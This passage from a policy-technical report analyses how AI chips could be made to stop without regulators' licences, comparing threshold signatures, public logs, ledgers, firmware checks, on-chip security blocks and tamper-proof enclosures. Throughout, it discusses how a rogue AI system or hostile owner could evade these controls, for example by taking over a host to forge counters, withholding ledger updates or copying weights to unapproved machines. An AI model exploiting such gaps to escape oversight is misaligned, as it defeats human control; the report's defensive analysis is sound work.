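A government that orders a shutdown by law can exempt its own armed forces and the companies that work with them, and Buterin expects that it would. He objects to export controls for a similar reason, since they rely on trusting one side and not the other. The weekly signature is meant to prevent such exemptions, because a message that kept an army's chips running would also let everyone else's run.

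But that is true only if the message becomes public. The three bodies could sign in secret and give the result to one army, which would have good reason not to share it. Buterin suggests that, "if desired", the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. The army could then not use the message until everyone else could read it. Buterin treats this proof as optional, but without it, or some other proof of publication, a secret exemption could defeat the all-or-nothing property. The scheme uses the ledger only to prove publication, not to hold tokens, count votes or run contracts.

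All-or-nothing control is a poor way to deal with an ordinary rogue system. If the system is running on 20 of a data centre's 1,000 chips, the signers can stop it only by stopping the world's industrial AI hardware. They would also have to wait for the current signature to expire, which takes three and a half days on average and up to seven. Buterin argues that reducing compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a "fast-paced battle" between humans and a runaway AI, but the AI would keep its full computing power during that wait. He acknowledges that the scheme has holes and is only a stopgap, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

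### Shared control without a ledger, and ledgers without chips

Several policy researchers have proposed shared control of chips using signatures alone. Sastry and colleagues describe multiparty control as a way to give governments, auditors or an international body "votes" and "vetoes" over large amounts of compute. They compare this to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and suggest that only extreme scenarios may justify it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) also raises the possibility of chips that need cryptographic consensus from several parties.

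*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops David Dalrymple's idea of a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, with a separate processor inside that can enforce a set of rules. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes an agreement whose member states would configure these processors to accept new rules only if all the members, or a large fraction of them, had signed the change. Signatures alone would then serve the same purpose as Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contract.

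Ansari lists open questions about multiparty control, including how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what happens when a signatory doesn't respond in time. A smart contract could automatically apply a rule about late signatures, but the parties would still have to agree on the rule.

Some proposals use a blockchain only to keep records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set size. It suggests blockchain-based serial numbers as one way to track chips from the factory onwards. Regulators or an international body would grant permission, and the paper calls for a centralised registry of who owns each chip.

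The nearest proposal from 2026 is Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, who would have the people affected by an AI agent decide how much compute it gets. Supporters and opponents contribute units of a special currency, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

The formula favours many small contributors over one rich one. In the paper's example, five supporters contribute 4 units each, 20 in total, and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters' strength is nevertheless (5 × √4)² = 100, while the opponent's is 36. If the difference exceeds a set margin, the agent receives a signed licence with a compute budget and an expiry date. A separate safety ceiling, which no vote can raise, limits the budget.

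A ledger could count these votes in public, but the chip would respond only to the licence. Chandra and colleagues stress that the real authority is whoever holds the key that signs licences. If a group voted on a blockchain but left the key with one official, that official could ignore the vote. The scheme also excludes agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, so it was not meant to stop a dangerous rogue system.

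Other recent proposals use a ledger to control something other than chips. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes ETHOS, which Chaffer and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a global registry of AI agents, with compliance tokens tied to each agent. An agent that never registered would lack the tokens, but any chip would still run it. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, posted on a European Commission discussion site, would let AI systems compute freely but withhold the keys their outputs need to take effect, for example to complete a payment. Remy Wehrung, commenting on it in June 2026, argued for putting those keys under a permissioned ledger, because a central certificate authority would be a single target for attackers and political pressure. Wehrung thinks a shared ledger would also settle who owns the system, but somebody would still have to choose the ledger's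 members, which is much the same political question.

### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature can't prove that the signers approved nothing else, or that they haven't changed their minds since. If regulators replace one set of rules with another, the signature on the old set still passes verification on a chip that hasn't received the new one.

Regulators could also issue contradictory licences. Suppose nine regulators set a monthly limit of one million chip-hours, and any five can sign a licence. One group of five grants 800,000 chip-hours to one company, and another group of five grants 800,000 to a second. Each licence is within the limit, but together they exceed it. The two groups must share at least one member, who would notice the conflict if honest and attentive. If k of n regulators must sign, any two groups share at least 2k − n members. With a threshold of five, the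 protection can depend on one person. Raising the threshold to seven means at least five people would have to sign both licences, which prevents most contradictions without a ledger but lets any three regulators block a licence by refusing to sign.

No threshold prevents secret licences, because a group large enough to grant a licence openly can also grant one privately. The remedy is to make chips reject unpublished licences. The web already has a system of this kind that works without a blockchain. Browsers trust a website if a certificate authority has signed its certificate. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves a validly signed certificate for Google's domains, and Google had no way of knowing that it existed.

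The response was Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs whose operators can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. Major browsers now reject certificates without evidence that they were submitted to these logs, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. In *On the dangers of a blockchain monoculture*, Tony Arcieri points out that the system shares many of Bitcoin's properties, although he would not call it a blockchain. A similar log could list every licence for AI chips. Everybody could then see if five regulators had signed a bad licence, though the log would not stop them from signing it.

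The operator of a log could show the chips a version that includes a secret licence and show everyone else a version without it. This matters for military users because outsiders can detect the deception only by comparing versions, and the people running a closed military data centre have no reason to disclose the version their chips received. The obvious fix is to have several independent organisations sign each new version of the log, and to have the chips reject any version without the required signatures. If those organisations are rivals and most of them must sign, the log differs from a permissioned ledger mainly in lacking a contract that rejects entries which break the rules.

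### Five arrangements compared

The table assumes nine organisations, any five of which can grant a licence. If there is a log or ledger, the chips reject any licence not on it. The permissioned ledger accepts a new block after seven of its nine maintainers have signed it, because the threshold is more than two thirds.

| Arrangement | Who could issue a secret licence | Contradictory licences | Who could block an entry | Delay after the decision | Cost | Whom outsiders must trust |
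|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator's key | The regulator, or a thief with the key | Possible at any time | The regulator | Seconds | Lowest | One organisation |
| Threshold signature, no ledger | Any five signers | Possible if one signer approves both | Any five signers | Time to collect five signatures | Low | Five honest signers |
| Public log | Five signers and the log's operator | Visible afterwards | The operator, or any five signers | Seconds to about a day | Low | The signers, and an operator whom outsiders can check |
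| Permissioned ledger | Five signers and seven maintainers | A contract can reject them | Any three maintainers, or any five signers | Seconds | Nine sets of servers and staff | The signers, and three honest maintainers |
| Public ledger | Five signers and whoever controls most of the network | A contract can reject them | Any five signers; hard for others | Minutes to an hour | A fee for each entry; limited capacity | The signers, and most of a large open network |

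The permissioned ledger gives less protection than the table suggests if the same nine organisations both sign licences and maintain the record. Five organisations that wanted to issue a secret licence would then need to recruit only two more. Using different organisations to maintain the record would make this harder but cost more.

Any three maintainers of the permissioned ledger can censor an entry by refusing to sign the block that contains it. This lets them keep a rogue system running if chips run until a withdrawal appears on the ledger, or shut down everybody's legitimate work if chips stop unless a renewal appears. The coin-fed scheme and Buterin's weekly signature both rely on renewals, which are safer against a rogue system but disrupt more legitimate work when something merely breaks.

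The burden of using a blockchain depends mostly on how many entries the gate needs. Wüst and Gervais, two computer scientists at ETH Zurich, report in *Do you need a Blockchain?* (2017) that Bitcoin can handle about seven transactions a second and could perhaps reach 66 without weakening its security, while the card network Visa peaks at more than 50,000. If each of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents needed its own entry every hour, the gate would produce about 5,600 entries a second, which an ordinary database could handle but Bitcoin could not. Weekly licences would reduce that to about 33 a second. Buterin's scheme needs one published message a week, however many chips there are.

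Regulators could also put a single hash on the ledger to stand for a list of a million licences. That would solve the capacity problem, but a hash reveals nothing about the list. To rule out secret licences, they would also have to publish the list and make sure it stays available.

### Does the gate need a blockchain?

Wüst and Gervais advise against a blockchain if the system doesn't need to store data, if only one party writes to it, or if a trusted third party that is always online could keep the record. Otherwise, their recommendation depends on whether all the writers are known, whether they trust one another, and whether the public must be able to check the record. Writers who are all known and trust one another can share a database. If they are known but don't trust one another, they should use a permissioned ledger, and if some are unknown, they need a public one.

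A single country's regulator fails the test at an early step because only one party writes the record. Nine agencies of the same government probably fail too, since they could ask one agency or a court to keep the record. The weekly signature is harder to classify. A chip needs to check only the current message, so there is almost nothing to store, but the scheme requires publication and the flow chart doesn't include a public log.

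The test favours a blockchain only when rivals share control. Suppose the United States, China and seven other governments agree to limit AI training, with a quota for each. They need a record of the quotas and what each country has used. All nine write to it, know who the others are, and don't trust one another. If they can't agree on an outside body to keep the record, the test favours a permissioned ledger, which should be publicly readable if the public is to check it too. The test still does not favour building a new public ledger, though the governments could use an existing one as a notice board.

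The best argument for a ledger comes from this case. Each government could keep its own full copy of the record and see every permission that chips under the gate would accept, including those for its rivals, so none would have to query another's server to find out whether a secret exemption existed. A contract could also reject any entry that broke a quota before a chip acted on it, whereas a log would reveal the breach only after the licence was valid.

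That argument holds only in an unusual political situation, in which governments trust one another enough to put their AI chips under joint control but can't agree on anyone to keep the records. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, to run their registry. If governments accepted such a body and it was always online, Wüst and Gervais would advise against a blockchain. Governments might also dislike a readable list of permissions, since each could use it to see how much computing the others were doing. Zero-knowledge proofs could hide the details but would make the system somewhat slower.

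Sceptics think even this test is too generous. David Gerard's reply, also titled *Do you need a Blockchain?* (2018), finds the flow chart mostly plausible but its authors more optimistic about blockchains than the evidence warrants. The Bank of Canada's *Blockchain Revolution Without the Blockchain* (2018) attributes most of the promised benefits to conventional elements such as encryption and smart contracts. It adds that applications that do need a distributed system may work better with a different kind of distributed database.

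Experience with supply chains supports this. Skuchain, a company selling blockchain tracking of goods, acknowledged to Wüst and Gervais that a single trusted record would be enough for most of what it offered. They point out that a ledger can't check whether a crate has arrived, and that if everyone trusts the person who records the arrival, an ordinary database is enough. They allow that a secure link between the physical goods and the digital record might change this conclusion. The same reasoning applies to registers of AI chips, but chips could provide part of such a link because, unlike a crate, a chip with its own private key can sign statements about itself.

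The evidence favours the simpler designs for most purposes. One country's regulators would get nearly all the protection they need from a threshold signature and a public log. A worldwide pause of the kind Buterin describes needs proof of publication, which a log could also provide if rival governments signed each version of it. A full ledger with a smart contract is justified mainly when rivals want automatically enforced quotas and will not let anyone else do the counting.

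## How can a chip be made to stop without permission?

Licensing works only if chips stop when no licence arrives, however regulators sign and publish it. An owner could block a stop command sent over the internet by disconnecting the chip, and Petrie points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. The chip therefore has to be off by default and run only while it holds a recent licence. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go.

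Regulators can withdraw permission if they stop issuing licences. To protect lawful owners if the supply is interrupted, Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

### Licensing through a firmware update

Two reports from January 2024 developed the idea of offline licensing, in which a chip needs regularly renewed licences but can check them without a network connection. CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block the chip unless its firmware and licence were up to date. Ansari recounts that RAND, another US think tank, described a version in which a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

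Three months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

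When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence in local memory. It checks that the licence carries this chip's identity number, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid. The firmware then records the licence number, adds the licence's cycles to a meter and lets the chip work. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip stops until it finds another licence. Switching off the power erases any remaining cycles.

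The design depends on three hardware features. Firmware verification makes the chip run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an owner can't load a version that lacks the licence check. Rollback protection blocks older versions that the manufacturer signed before the check was added. Secure non-volatile memory stores the record of used licences, keeps it when the power is off, and resists rewriting by the owner. Without this resistance, an owner could restore an earlier record and reuse a licence.

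Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists firmware authentication and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 has the third feature too, because rollback protection needs somewhere safe to store the oldest permitted version number. It is unclear how much of that memory is free. Petrie guesses at tens or hundreds of spare bits, held in tiny fuses that a chip can blow but not restore. If each licence used up one of 100 spare bits, a chip with a five-year life could accept only 100 licences, and each would have to last about 18 days. Regulators who withdrew permission might then wait more than two weeks for the chip to stop. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a request containing fresh random data each time it starts, so that it needs no record of old licences.

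Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment a year at best. In February 2026, well after that year had passed, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues wrote in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 still had no built-in hardware-level oversight.

The main weakness of the firmware design is its exposure to physical attack. Someone with the chip on a workbench can interfere with the circuits while they check a signature, or with the wires that carry the meter's readings. Petrie expected such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A rogue AI system with only network access would need human help to carry them out, so this weakness matters more when the adversary is a smuggler or a government. A software flaw would be more useful to a rogue system.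 If one signed firmware release contains a flaw, attackers can exploit it on every chip that still accepts that release.

The design also gives the chip maker a power that no vote on a ledger could limit. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip accepts the firmware because the maker signed it. The maker, or a thief with its signing key, could therefore release firmware that contains someone else's key or has no licence check.

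### Thousands of locks on one chip

In 2025, Petrie moved the check from firmware into the chip's circuits. This design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each controls a simple but necessary piece of the chip's work, such as routing data in one direction or another, and each runs the same cycle independently:

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero, so the circuit it controls does not work.
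2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. The chip passes this to its owner, who sends it to the authority that grants licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its own wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts its circuit again.

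A licence works only for the nonce it names, so an owner could reuse an old one only if a nonce came up twice. Suppose a million chips with 1,000 blocks each used two licences per block every day for five years. They would get through 3.65 trillion licences, and the chance of a new nonce matching any of the old ones would be about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie gives 1 in 10^25, having counted ten times too many licences, which makes no practical difference.)

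Because the public key is part of the circuit, neither the owner nor a firmware update can change it. It isn't secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it out of the chip. But a chip built for one authority's key can't switch to another's later.

The blocks take up little room. A compact signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as the H100, the share is

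40,000 × 10,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The blocks would also complicate chip layout, and a faulty block could halt a lawful user's work. The nonces also have to leave the chip. Petrie estimates their total size at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes at 16 bytes each. Operators who keep a data centre off the internet may object to sending them out, since random-looking numbers could hide leaked secrets.

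Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from covertly unlocking chips in bulk. A more ambitious goal is to stop a state that possesses the chips and may have people inside the companies that design and make them. In both cases, the aim is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A billion-dollar project could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, so unlocking a chip would have to cost more than that or take too long to be worthwhile.

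Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs to find only one gap. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control, and then start again on the next chip. Interference that occasionally defeats a single check would have to succeed thousands of times.

This argument covers only attacks on one block at a time, not a design mistake, which the manufacturer would copy into every block, or a stolen signing key, which would unlock them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. That block would store 10,000 secret random bits, and the authority would keep a copy. Each licence would have to contain 50 of the bits, chosen at random by the block. After 100 licences, enough for five years of monthly renewals and some restarts, an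 eavesdropper would know at most half the secret and so about 25 of the next 50 bits. Guessing the other 25 would take up to 2^25 attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

Nobody has publicly shown a chip with these blocks, so the case for their strength rests on analysis. Ansari adds that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary around them. Even if the design meets its 10,000-chip goal, it could still let through the one or two chips that a small rogue system needs.

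### A processor that can inspect the work

A chip with an ordinary licence can run a stolen AI model as easily as a weather forecast. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which grew out of David Dalrymple's idea of a tamper-proof enclosure, are meant to tell such uses apart. The design puts a simpler "guarantee processor" in the same enclosure as the AI chip. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour placing this processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The processor could then read, encrypt or cut off the traffic.

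This makes it possible to count the computation behind a model that thousands of chips trained together. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each message between chips carries a list of how much computation each contributing chip has done. The receiver compares this list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which adds up to the correct 3,000. If each message carried only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips exchange.

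A developer could try to evade a limit by stopping a run just below it and loading the partly trained model back in as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest accepting large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has examined it or it is old enough. A developer could prove the data's age with a hash of it that has been on a public blockchain for, say, three months. The blockchain is used in this scheme only to provide a trustworthy date. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, a model that needed 10^27 operations would take ten runs and more than two years.

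The guarantee processor could also control which chips work together, by sharing decryption keys only with approved ones, and could confirm that a developer had run a safety test during training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes what may be the most useful rule against rogue systems, which would let a model's weights leave the device only in encrypted form and let only approved devices decrypt them. An AI system that copied its weights to an unapproved rented machine couldn't run them there. The rule would not affect models whose weights are already public or stop an agent from misbehaving on an approved device.

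Checking what a program does is harder than counting its operations. Petrie and Aarne consider detailed logs for auditors, but these expose trade secrets. Software could instead classify the work from power use and network traffic, though it would make mistakes that a determined developer could exploit. A more robust method is to have developers declare each operation and have the guarantee processor repeat a random sample. Double-checking one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip takes about 1/192 of the chip's capacity. Encrypting the fast links between chips would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power.

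All of this fails if the owner can open the enclosure and bypass the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that it has been opened, which may be enough in data centres they can visit. Smuggled chips need an enclosure that reacts to tampering on its own. It might have a fine conductive mesh in its walls and a battery-powered circuit that permanently disables the chip when the mesh breaks. It would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and for security it should not be opened, even for repairs. Enclosing many chips together is quicker to engineer but makes a failure inside more likely.

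Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best existing enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. In April 2025, only four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, held the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the standard's designers did not explicitly have state attackers in mind, so even the top rating offers limited reassurance.

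### How close the hardware is

FlexHEG's designers are "confident that some variant" is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed offline licensing at a workshop in August 2024. The resulting report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats protection against tampering as an open research problem.

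As a cheaper first step, Ansari suggests that regulators use the counters that already track operations on the H100. They would do this with cooperative domestic companies and keep enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. Ansari concedes that the counters are the weakest option against a hostile owner. Monfared and colleagues explain that anyone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. A rogue system that had taken over the host could do the same, so the counters would be least reliable in the situation the gate is meant for.

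New hardware also spreads slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add flexHEG to the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI. If a manufacturer started in January 2027, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. Parts added to finished machines, such as a modified network card, would be faster to introduce, but an owner could detach them more easily. Buyers who want security built into the chip have to approach the manufacturer while it is still planning the architecture, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

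Prototypes so far cover parts of the mechanism, but none of the examples below is an AI chip that halts without a licence. One flexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which helps identify the workload but doesn't stop it. A team listed in the PL Network directory is designing hardware that checks usage against policies and disables itself after a violation, and says it has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong. At the security conference BSides Las Vegas in 2025, presenters demonstrated a tamper response that physically destroys a GPU.

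Commercial chips are gaining some of the necessary features. In early 2025, confidential computing on GPUs did not work across several chips. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends it to a rack of 72 GPUs. A talk titled *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending the current "patchwork" of such technologies to an entire data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check.

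But confidential computing protects a customer's data from the machine's operator, while a gate has to stop the operator from using the machine at all. Confidential computing's known weakness to physical attack is also becoming more serious. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes work by Daniel Genkin that exposed major vulnerabilities in trusted execution environments. Chip makers may be able to do more than they admit in public. Nvidia representatives privately told a US congressman that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But tracking a chip is a much smaller step than making it stop.

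### What the hardware leaves undecided

Petrie does not settle who should authorise the chips, or how. In a 2024 paper, Petrie advised against letting chip makers decide, because they might approve customers to avoid the bad publicity of turning them away. In 2025, Petrie mentioned national regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates, but left the question out of scope.

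A ledger could record who approved what. But a security block contains little more than a signature checker, a random number generator and a counter, so another party would have to read the ledger and issue a licence based on the entry. A guarantee processor runs general-purpose programs and could, in principle, check the ledger directly.

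## How would a chip learn what the ledger has decided?

An AI chip in a data centre has no direct connection to a ledger. Every message reaches it through cables, switches and software that belong to its owner, who can drop a message, delay it or replace it with an older one. A rogue system that has taken over the host computer can do the same. Petrie therefore treats everything outside a security block as untrusted, but doesn't say how a ledger's decision would reach the block. Buterin's *d/acc* discusses the question only in a parenthetical remark.

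Signers could read the ledger and send the chip an ordinary licence, the chip could follow the ledger itself, or the chip could check a short proof that the decision was recorded there. Wallets, and bridges that move assets between ledgers, already use software that can read a ledger from a small device. Nobody has publicly shown such software controlling an AI chip.

### Signers who read the ledger

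Suppose each of the nine regulators keeps a full copy of the ledger. Once an approval is final, five of them jointly sign a licence for the nonce the chip generated. A security block on the chip is enough to store a public key, the nonce and the remaining allowance, and to check one signature per licence.

An owner who hides messages only deprives the chip of licences, and showing it a false branch of the ledger has no effect because the chip does not read the ledger. Delaying a licence is more useful to the owner, because the allowance counts operations and Petrie's design sets no deadline for loading a licence. An owner could request a licence on Monday, leave the chip powered but idle, and load the licence on Thursday, after the regulators had withdrawn permission. The chip could prevent this by counting elapsed time from the moment it generated the nonce, so that a one-day licence loaded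 three days later would already have expired.

The signers are the main weakness, because the chip will accept a secret licence from any five of them.

### A light client on the chip

A chip that followed the ledger itself would not have to rely on the signers to report it honestly. It could do this as a light client, which downloads only the header of each block, a summary that includes hashes of the contents. *Depermissioning Web3* (2025) gives the example of an 80-byte header for a one-megabyte block. To show that a block contains a permission, somebody supplies a short list of hashes connecting the entry to the header. But light clients still depend on full nodes for the newest headers, and in a data centre the owner controls which nodes the chip can reach.

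Ethereum's *Altair Light Client* specification is meant for devices such as phones, which can't check signatures from all of Ethereum's roughly 900,000 validators, the participants who lock up currency and vote on blocks. Ethereum therefore picks 512 validators every 27.3 hours as a "sync committee", and a light client accepts a block header if two thirds of the committee have signed it. In *MECURY* (2024), a design for exchanging currency between ledgers, a trusted execution environment follows Ethereum this way, storing the members of the current and next committees and the finalised headers.

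The public keys of two committees take up about 49 kilobytes, at 48 bytes per key. Storing them in ordinary on-chip memory, which uses six transistors per bit, would take 2.4 million transistors, 60 times as many as a whole security block. A single copy would be negligible on an H100, but one for each of 10,000 security blocks would use 30% of the chip's transistors. The blocks would have to share one light client, which would bring back the single point of attack that Petrie's design is meant to avoid.

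The sync committee is also a weak basis for trust. Lion (2026) points out in *EIP-8390*, a draft proposal to abolish the committee, that it represents 0.06% of the validators and that Ethereum doesn't penalise members who sign a header for a chain that doesn't exist. An attacker who hacked or bribed 342 of the 512 members could show a chip a false branch containing a permission that nobody had granted.

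If Ethereum adopts the proposal, every light client that relies on the committee will stop working until someone updates it. This would be a nuisance for a phone app, but a chip with the old rules built into its circuits would halt permanently. Making the rules updatable would let the chip recover, but it would then depend on whoever signs the updates.

A permissioned ledger is much easier for a chip to follow. *Ekiden* (2018), which combines trusted hardware with a blockchain, notes that signatures from enough of the maintainers can prove that an entry is on such a ledger. If seven of nine maintainers had to sign, the chip would store nine public keys and check seven signatures. This is little more work than checking a licence, but the chip relies on the maintainers much as it would have relied on the licence's signers.

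### Genuine entries that are out of date

An owner can mislead a light client without forging anything, by withholding new headers. If the owner stops forwarding them on Monday night and the regulators withdraw permission on Tuesday, all the signatures the chip has checked are valid, and its latest header still shows the permission in force.

Light clients normally use a clock to detect when their newest header is too old. Nethereum, a software library for Ethereum, does this by checking updates against the time of day. *A Tendermint Light Client* (2020), written for another family of ledgers, requires the device's clock to agree roughly with the ledger's. But in a data centre, the owner can set the clock. *Ekiden* concludes that without a synchronised clock "there is no definitive countermeasure" against someone who delays messages from the ledger. It therefore has the ledger reject any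 result based on out-of-date information. A gate can't use this defence, because a rogue system doesn't need to post its work on a ledger.

The owner can also exploit a restart if the chip saves its record of the ledger on an ordinary disk, by replacing that record with last month's copy. In *The Forking Way*, Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 29 systems that combine trusted hardware with ledgers. They explain that a machine's owner can restore old data or run duplicate copies of a program, and found that three production-ready platforms were vulnerable to duplication.

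A nonce is the best way to stop a chip's owner from passing off last month's ledger as today's. The chip generates a new nonce, someone publishes it on the ledger, and the chip accepts only a branch that contains it. Last month's ledger can't contain the nonce because it didn't exist then.

On a ledger such as Bitcoin, where nodes compete to solve puzzles, an owner could still isolate a chip and feed it a private branch. *Ekiden* counters this with a time limit. The hardware reads a trusted timer when it issues the nonce (t₁) and again when it receives the blocks (t₂), and accepts them only if

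t₂ − t₁ < n × τ × ε,

where n is the number of blocks confirming the entry, τ is the ledger's usual time per block, and ε allows for slow spells. An attacker with much less computing power than the network can't produce n blocks in time. With n = 80 and ε = 1.6, an attacker with a quarter of the network's power would need about 2^112 hashes to forge a proof, while an honest proof would fail about once in 500,000 attempts. But 80 Bitcoin blocks take more than 13 hours, which rules out hourly licences.

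*Ekiden* can also take the time from internet servers over an encrypted connection. Whoever ran those servers could then keep chips running by reporting the wrong time. Researchers are developing more compact proofs for puzzle-based ledgers, but *Catching the Fly* (Perazzo and Capecchi, 2026) describes one of the main methods, FlyClient, as still experimental.

### A proof that the decision was published

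The chip could check a zero-knowledge proof instead of a committee's signatures. A powerful computer verifies the votes of the whole validator set and produces a proof that it did so correctly. The proof is useful here because it is short and quick to check, not because it hides anything. The chip has to store the last ledger state it accepted and a fingerprint of the program the proof refers to.

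The cost of these proofs has fallen quickly. Lion reports that one GPU can now prove finality for all of Ethereum's active validators within an epoch, a 6.4-minute voting round, and that checking the proof takes milliseconds. According to *The Signal*, a Boundless project that publishes such proofs, each one cost about $30 in mid-2025. At that price, proving all 225 epochs in a day would cost $6,750, or about $2.5 million a year. Every chip can use the same proof, so a gate covering a million chips would cost about $2.50 per chip per year for proofs. A guarantee processor could probably run the check, but a security block is far too small.

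Lion and Boundless disagree about how much protection the proof gives. Lion argues that it carries Ethereum's full guarantee, under which reversing a finalised entry would cost validators a third of all the currency they have locked up. Boundless says this doesn't hold for its proofs on their own. The votes are hidden inside the proof, so nobody may be able to use them to punish the culprits, and validators who have already withdrawn their deposits could sign a false history without losing anything. Boundless's caution is more relevant to AI chips, because an owner can isolate a chip for months and nobody outside would see the proofs it received.

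The proofs also stop when Ethereum is disrupted. Boundless requires validators holding 85% of the total deposits to take part, and if finality stalls for more than about seven epochs (45 minutes), its system can't continue without a new trusted starting point. In a gate, somebody would have to send that starting point to every chip, and could send a false one.

Even a sound proof that a permission was published does not show that it is still in force, because the regulators may have withdrawn it in a later block. The chip needs to know the value of the permission's ledger entry as of a particular block. *Guppy* (Danezis, Maram et al., 2026) gives a way to prove this on fast ledgers such as Sui, whose validators don't publish a summary of everything on the ledger. The complete proof is about 150 kilobytes and is ready two to four seconds after the block. The chip would also need the validators'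 public keys, which change about once a day. An owner could still present a proof for an old block, so the chip needs a nonce or a reliable clock here too.

### Two billion licences a day

Petrie's example of a million chips, each with 1,000 security blocks that use two licences a day, requires

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23,000 licences a second,

or 2 billion a day. A few servers could produce ordinary signatures at this rate. Threshold signatures would be much harder, because five regulators would have to exchange messages for every licence.

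Putting each licence on a ledger would be impractical. Danezis and colleagues measured Sui's activity over a month in 2025 and found an average of 336 changes to stored objects a second, with a peak equivalent to about 8,700. These figures measure use, not maximum capacity, but the gate alone would add nearly three times the peak. The signers would issue about 278,000 licences between one Ethereum block and the next. At 64 bytes each, the signatures would take up almost 18 megabytes, far more than a block can hold. Ethereum's developers are testing blocks more than three times larger, but these would still be too small. In *Ethereum Is Testing Blocks Over 3 Times Bigger*, Daodu (2026) reported in October that the upgrade had no launch date.

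The ledger could instead hold one decision per period, such as permission for a data centre to run 1,000 chips until Friday, and the signers could issue licences under it. Alternatively, one hash could cover a whole round of licences. The signers would arrange the billion nonces in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single 32-byte hash remained after 30 steps. The regulators would sign and publish only that final hash. Each security block would receive the 30 hashes (960 bytes) that connect its own nonce to the final hash. A chip would download about 2 megabytes a day, and the ledger would need two entries a day instead of 2 billion.

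### One message for every chip

Buterin wants the weekly signatures to authorize either every chip or none, so the same message must work on every chip. That message can't include a nonce from each chip, but without a nonce, nothing stops an owner from giving a chip last week's message again. A Merkle tree would let one signature cover many chips' nonces, but the signers could leave out one company's nonces and stop only its chips.

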